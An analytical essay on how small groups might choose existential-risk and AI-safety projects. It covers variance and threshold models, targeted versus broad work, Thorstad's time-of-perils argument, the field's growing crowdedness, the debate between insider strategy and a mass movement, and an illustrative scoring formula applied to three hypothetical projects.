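A commenter on Ngo's 2018 post suggested that the right amount of variance depends on how safe the world already is. Suppose humanity survives if its level of safety ends up above some threshold. A gamble may be the only way to reach the threshold if humanity is heading for a level below it, but mostly adds ways to fail if humanity is already heading for a level above it. Similarly, a football team that is losing in the last minute may send its goalkeeper forward to help score, but a winning team has no reason to take that risk.

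For example, suppose the threshold is 100 and the final level follows a bell curve. The standard deviation measures how spread out the results are, and about two-thirds of them fall within one standard deviation of the average.

| Expected level of safety | Chance of passing 100 with a standard deviation of 5 | Chance with a standard deviation of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 2% | 31% |
| 110 | 98% | 69% |

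At an expected level of 90, the wider spread makes survival about fourteen times as likely, but at 110 it raises the chance of failure from 2% to 31%. The commenter thought this might explain the whole disagreement, if Pace believed humanity was below the threshold and Ngo believed it was above.

Ngo partly agreed, but replied that raising the chance of survival is good whatever the current level. He suggested a different model in which each percentage point of reduction is harder than the last, so that going from a 32% risk to 16% is as difficult as going from 16% to 8%. An attempt can also go wrong and raise the risk from 32% to 64%. He said that the current level of risk affects whether a gamble is wise in that model too.

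Suppose a project is equally likely to halve the risk or double it. If the risk starts at 32%, it ends at 16% or 64%, so the average rises to 40%. If it starts at 80%, it ends at 40% or the maximum of 100%, so the average falls to 70%. With even odds, the project lowers the average risk only if the starting risk is above about 67%. If the starting risk is below 50%, a project like this needs more than a two-thirds chance of success to be worth trying. Ord's estimate of a 1 in 10 risk from AI is well within the range where caution is better, but some people in the field think catastrophe is very likely, and they have reason to accept riskier plans.

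The threshold model has serious limits as a guide to action. Nobody can measure humanity's level of safety, and people who disagree about it will recommend opposite strategies for the same project. The model also treats survival as a single test, but a civilisation that passes this year can fail the next. And the table shows the effect of changing the spread of results for the whole world, which no small group can do. Suppose the expected level is 90 and the world's standard deviation is already 20. A group whose project adds an independent standard deviation of 5 raises the total to only about 20.6 and increases the chance of survival by half a percentage point. A group that raises the expected level by one point increases that chance by 1.8 percentage points. For most small groups, then, the average effect of a project matters more than its variance.

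### Targeted and broad work

A group also has to decide how closely to aim at a particular danger. Beckstead (2013), in *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, distinguished targeted from broad attempts to improve the distant future. Targeted attempts aim at a specific effect, such as stopping an asteroid, while broad ones, such as better education for talented young people, rely on ripple effects that nobody can predict in detail. Many projects, such as teaching children to care about future generations, lie somewhere between.

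EA Forum's *Broad vs. narrow interventions* distinguishes two senses in which a project can be "broad". It may work through many paths, and each path may have many steps. Promoting peace is broad in both senses, because it could prevent a catastrophe in countless ways, each with many steps. More paths can make up for more steps. A plan with two steps that each have a 50% chance of success will work 25% of the time. One path with five such steps will work only 3% of the time, but ten independent paths of that length give a 27% chance that at least one succeeds.

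Several writers have used history to argue for broad work. Beckstead imagines somebody in 1500 who read about a telephone in a novel and wanted people in the future to communicate quickly over long distances. Drafting telephone designs would have been useless, but teaching, or defending science against its enemies, might have helped. The blogger Gwern Branwen gives the example of an Englishman of the same period who spent his life studying the Devil to prevent the end of the world. He would have done more good by making scientific discoveries or investing in the economy.

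Ord answers that the comparison with 1500 is misleading. Most of today's existential risk comes from technologies developed since about the mid-twentieth century, so we can now study the danger directly. He adds that broad work receives tens of thousands of times as much funding as targeted work, so even people who disagree somewhat about which kind works better should give the next dollar to targeted work.

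This argument is strong for broad work in general, but it applies to some projects less than others. Governments spend enormous sums on schools, yet very few people work on making official forecasts more accurate, one of the broad projects that interest Beckstead. If forecasters had to state precise probabilities and keep a public record of their mistakes, officials might make better decisions about dangers that nobody has thought of yet.

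Beckstead left the choice open in 2013. He suggested that speeding up economic and technical progress could shorten a dangerous period. His rough calculation assumed a 1% chance of war between major nuclear powers over the next century, a 1% chance that such a war would become a major nuclear war, and a 1% chance that this would cause extinction. If faster progress got society through the same period in 99 years, the risk of war would fall by a hundredth, and the chance of extinction would fall by one in a hundred million. If civilisation could last ten billion years, that would add a hundred years to its expected future. He admitted that somebody else could produce an equally plausible calculation in which faster progress shortened that expected future by a hundred years.

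By 2017 Beckstead had moved towards targeted work. He told Wiblin he had once suspected that better-informed people had an unpublished argument against worrying about AI, but after years of debate he had largely not heard one. He also thought broad aims such as economic growth were already popular. Wiblin added that growth helps people who do harm as well as those who do good. Beckstead still thought faster growth was probably good on balance, partly because growing societies tend to be more peaceful.

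He advised choosing between targeted and broad work according to how well a group thinks it can foresee the danger. A group that believes it can't predict anything more than five or ten years away should prefer broad work. This advice favours targeted work on DNA screening or existing AI systems, and broad work for a group worried about the twenty-second century.

### Pulling where few people resist

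Some targeted work attracts little opposition because few people have a view about it. In *Policy Tug-O-War*, the economist Robin Hanson compares politics to a tug-of-war over a few ropes, with a crowd pulling at each end. One rope might be the level of taxes, and another the amount of regulation. He notes that a single left–right scale accounts for about 85% of the variation in votes in the US Congress, although policies differ in thousands of other ways.

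Hanson compares policy debates to a tug-of-war and advises people who want to improve policy to pull the rope sideways. For example, they could ask whether this year's tax should depend on last year's income, keeping the total tax unchanged, rather than argue about whether taxes should be higher. Few people will bother to resist, and few will have thought about the question before, so a newcomer has a better chance of finding an improvement. On the main questions, a newcomer has very little influence and no good reason to think the other side is wrong.

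Ngo used the same image in 2018 when he argued that the community could influence AI policy without widespread public support. The community had the expertise, money and university connections to make officials listen, and he thought these would be enough for narrow measures that no party opposed.

Hanson admits that sideways proposals struggle to attract support or even attention. Baumgartner and colleagues found that lack of attention stops most lobbying proposals, so a group that avoids every popular quarrel may never get a vote on its idea. Officials will also suspect people who don't clearly belong to either side. Hanson's advice therefore works best for decisions that a few officials can make without a public fight, such as the technical details of a rule that a legislature has already passed.

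A proposal that starts outside the main political dispute can also become part of it. A rule about testing AI models was obscure in 2018, but by the 2026 elections both sides were spending tens of millions of dollars to influence AI regulation. A group that wants to follow Hanson's advice now has to look for details of AI policy that neither side has taken up.

### If later centuries stay dangerous

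The choice of work also depends on how long its benefits last. *High Risk, Low Reward*, by the philosopher David Thorstad, starts from Parfit's comparison of a war that kills 99% of humanity with one that kills everyone. Survivors of the first war would probably rebuild civilisation, but the second would end it and prevent all the centuries that might have followed. According to Harris, in *Summary*, some people conclude that making extinction slightly less likely is by far the best use of money, ahead of work on poverty or global health.

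Thorstad objects that those later centuries will have dangers of their own. His *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022) presents a simple model. Suppose every century is worth v if humanity survives it, and each has the same risk r of ending everything. The expected value of the future is:

V = v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r) / r

Now suppose a project cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and leaves later centuries as they were. The future is then worth:

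V′ = v[1 − (1 − f)r] / r

The difference between V′ and V is fv. So whatever the level of risk, halving this century's risk adds half the value of one century, and eliminating it adds the value of only one century.

With a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth four centuries, and halving the risk for this century raises that to 4.5. With a risk of 1%, the future is worth 99 centuries, and halving the risk for this century raises that to 99.5. The gain is half a century in both cases because halving a higher risk removes more danger but protects a proportionally shorter future.

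This is awkward for people who argue that existential risk deserves priority because it is so high. Their conclusion holds only if the risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level, which Thorstad calls the time of perils hypothesis. If the risk is 20% this century and 0.1% in every later one, halving this century's risk is worth a hundred centuries, compared with half a century if the risk stays at 20%. Thorstad thinks the evidence for such a fall is weak. Beckstead points out that a very long future is possible only if humanity can reach a state of very low risk, perhaps through better political institutions or surveillance, but this doesn't show that humanity is likely to reach one.

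Even if Thorstad is right, reducing existential risk can still be very valuable. Suppose eight billion people are alive throughout the century. A project that cut the century's risk by a thousandth would be worth about 800 million years of life, the same as saving 16 million people who would each have lived another fifty years. If he is right, though, the value is not astronomical, so a group has to compare the project's costs with those of other good causes.

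Halving a 20% existential risk in every century would gain humanity five centuries, compared with half a century if the risk were halved only in this one. This strengthens the case for lasting treaties over equally strong emergency measures, unless the danger is about to pass.

In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney write that the standard arguments for longtermism support only a minimal view. They reach no firm conclusion on the expansive view, which adds that there are many ways to improve the distant future and that these will remain available even after society has invested heavily in the best ones. If good opportunities are few, a small group should check carefully whether others have already taken them.

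### Does the advantage last?

AI safety is much less neglected than it was when Ngo wrote. Its full-time workforce nearly tripled between 2022 and 2025, and funders expected to more than triple their giving in 2026. If returns are logarithmic, that increase in giving would mean an extra dollar does less than a third as much good as it did in 2025. A group that spent $1 million on the 2026 elections would have added less than 1% to the spending of the two main political groups concerned with AI.

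But a growing field also creates opportunities. Suppose that in 2018 one group was promoting a rule for AI companies and had a 0.1% chance of getting it passed. If ten groups now promote the rule and public concern has raised the chance to 5%, the average group's share of that chance has risen from 0.1% to 0.5%, even though the field is ten times as crowded. An expert who knew how to write such a rule also had less opportunity to use that skill in 2018, because there was no bill to include the rule in.

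In his 2024 talk, published in 2025, Ngo also divided the history of effective altruism and AI safety into three waves. In the first, from about 2005 to 2013, a few researchers and bloggers worked out what mattered. In the second, the movement founded organisations and looked for a few very large successes. In the third, which includes the launch of ChatGPT and the founding of government AI safety institutes, the movement's actions began to affect the whole world.

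Ngo thought that each wave needed different abilities. The first needed people who would question what everyone else took for granted. The second needed people who could carry out a plan. It also needed firm moral rules, because people are tempted to deceive others when a project is growing quickly. He cited FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange run by Sam Bankman-Fried, as an extreme case. The third wave, he argued, needs people of good character who can adapt as circumstances change, because politics has few clear lines between right and wrong, so rules are no longer enough.

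He also argued that the search for rare big wins no longer suits the community. When a company fails, the loss falls mostly on its investors, but somebody who shapes AI regulation badly can do as much harm as they hoped to do good. In 2018, by contrast, Ngo hoped that a single new law might be the rare, extreme success that Pace was looking for.

His main cautionary example was the environmental movement. He claimed it had caused climate change by blocking nuclear power, and that environmental reviews now obstruct clean energy. He told his audience to take such claims at about 80% of their stated strength. Even 80% is too much for the nuclear power claim, since France gets most of its electricity from reactors and still burns oil and gas in cars and homes. But a movement can clearly delay something that would have served its aims.

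Ngo feared that AI safety could do the same. Restrictions on openly published models could slow research into how models work, and central control of AI could put dangerous power in a few hands. He described one camp that wants more central control because it worries that AI will let anybody cause a disaster, and another that wants less because it worries about concentrated power. A measure that reassures one camp may increase the danger that the other fears. Ngo suggested that perhaps half of the people working on AI safety were making things worse, and that nobody knew which half.

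This argument applies better to the community as a whole than to each group in it. Ten people working on an obscure problem in biosecurity may still be in something like the first wave, with few rivals and little power to do harm. Ngo's warning is most relevant to groups that are large, well connected or working on questions that governments are about to settle.

### Insiders or a mass movement?

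In 2018, Ngo thought popular support wasn't crucial. Since then, many people have come to think the community's habit of working privately with experts and officials was a mistake. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* cites a survey of 17 prominent AI safety experts about the field's mistakes. Their main complaints were that the field was too theoretical and too insular. Ngo, one of the 17, said it had relied too much on fundraising and private deals at the expense of its public image.

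The case for a mass movement rests partly on the AI industry's wealth. By spring 2026 Leading the Future, a political group that wants lighter AI regulation, had reported raising more than $75 million and claimed $140 million. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First argues that AI safety will never match the industry's money and influence unless it allies with larger groups of voters. He says Congress will pass some law on AI anyway, and that the people who organise will decide what is in it.

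Many voters already dislike AI. In an NBC News poll reported by Transformer, their overall opinion of AI was worse than that of ICE, the American immigration enforcement agency. But in a 2025 Seismic poll, existential risk ranked last among worries about AI in every demographic group. A protest against the AI race in San Francisco in March 2026 drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, far short of Chenoweth's 3.5% of the population.

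The writer Anton Leicht opposes building a popular movement. He thinks a campaign that tries to satisfy everybody will end up dropping existential risk, because the demands that attract a crowd, such as a halt to new data centres, don't necessarily make good policy. He sees the community's main strengths as its credibility as a source of expertise and the public's vague support for regulation, and he thinks a badly run movement could destroy both. One incident shows how that could happen. The Center for AI Safety parted ways with its new director of public engagement after little more than two weeks because he had talked about burning down AI laboratories. He later said he regretted the wording.

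Some people also fear that warnings of extinction will encourage violence. In April 2026 somebody threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house, and police arrested a 20-year-old who had reportedly posted in the online forum of the campaign group PauseAI, which condemned the attack. Transformer argues that decades of climate protest have led to little violence against oil executives, and that political organising gives angry people something better to do. One attack is too little evidence to settle whether the warnings encourage violence.

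The November elections fit parts of both arguments. Public anger helped candidates who wanted stricter oversight, as McCoy would expect. But much of that anger was about data centres, which is close to what Leicht feared, and a law that stops a data centre in one county may just move it to another.

A small group doesn't have to choose only one of the two approaches. It can't create a mass movement by itself, but it can give one what its campaigners lack, such as a workable clause on testing dangerous models. Experts often know what to ask politicians for but can't get them to act, while popular campaigners can create that pressure without knowing exactly what to request.

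### Three hypothetical projects

A simple score can help a group compare projects that seem very different. Let p be the chance that a project will be decisive, meaning that it would settle the matter if nobody else did the same work. Let s be how much it would then reduce the chance of an existential catastrophe, and let q be its replaceability, the chance that others would achieve the same thing anyway. Finally, let h be the chance that the project does serious harm and d the size of that harm. Then:

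Score = p × s × (1 − q) − h × d

The table applies this to three imaginary projects that cost the same. One drafts a rule requiring AI companies to report dangerous incidents. Another tries to invent a method for keeping powerful AI under control, which might also help companies build more powerful AI sooner. The third adds staff to a large public campaign against the AI industry. The numbers are illustrative. Benefits and harms are changes in the chance of catastrophe, in chances per million.

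| | Reporting rule | New safety method | Public campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of being decisive (p) | 10% | 1% | 2% |
| Benefit if decisive (s) | 100 | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| Replaceability (q) | 50% | 60% | 90% |
| Chance of serious harm (h) | 2% | 0.5% | 1% |
| Size of that harm (d) | 50 | 2,000 | 100 |
| Expected benefit | 5 | 20 | 2 |
| Expected harm | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| Score | 4 | 10 | 1 |

The safety method scores highest despite a 99% chance of not being decisive, as Pace would expect. But its lead is fragile. If its chance of serious harm were 0.8% instead of 0.5%, it would only tie with the reporting rule, and at 1% its score would be zero. Nobody can estimate such a small probability that accurately. Its score would also fall to zero if more researchers entered the field and raised its replaceability from 60% to 80%.

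The public campaign scores badly because one more group of staff adds little to it. If the same people instead wrote a clause on catastrophic risk that nobody else in the campaign was likely to write, replaceability might fall to 30%. With the other numbers unchanged, the score would rise from 1 to 13, the highest of all. A group's role in a project can therefore matter more than which project it joins.

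The score leaves out how long a benefit lasts, which can be very important, as Thorstad's model shows. A reporting rule that survives for fifty years may be worth more than a safety method that becomes obsolete in three. The group's own estimates are also likely to be too optimistic, especially about harm, and the unilateralist's curse makes this worse when several groups could act alone. People who don't share the group's hopes for a project should therefore estimate its risks separately.

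A method that Beckstead described to Wiblin for making hard career decisions would also suit this choice. He writes down the arguments on each side, lists what he is unsure about and names the option he would take if he had to decide immediately. Then he investigates the uncertainties he can reduce. The group in this example might provisionally choose the safety method and ask outside researchers whether it would also make AI more capable. If they thought it probably would, the group could switch to the reporting rule before spending much. Beckstead also warned against investigating until the right answer seems clear, because sometimes it never does.
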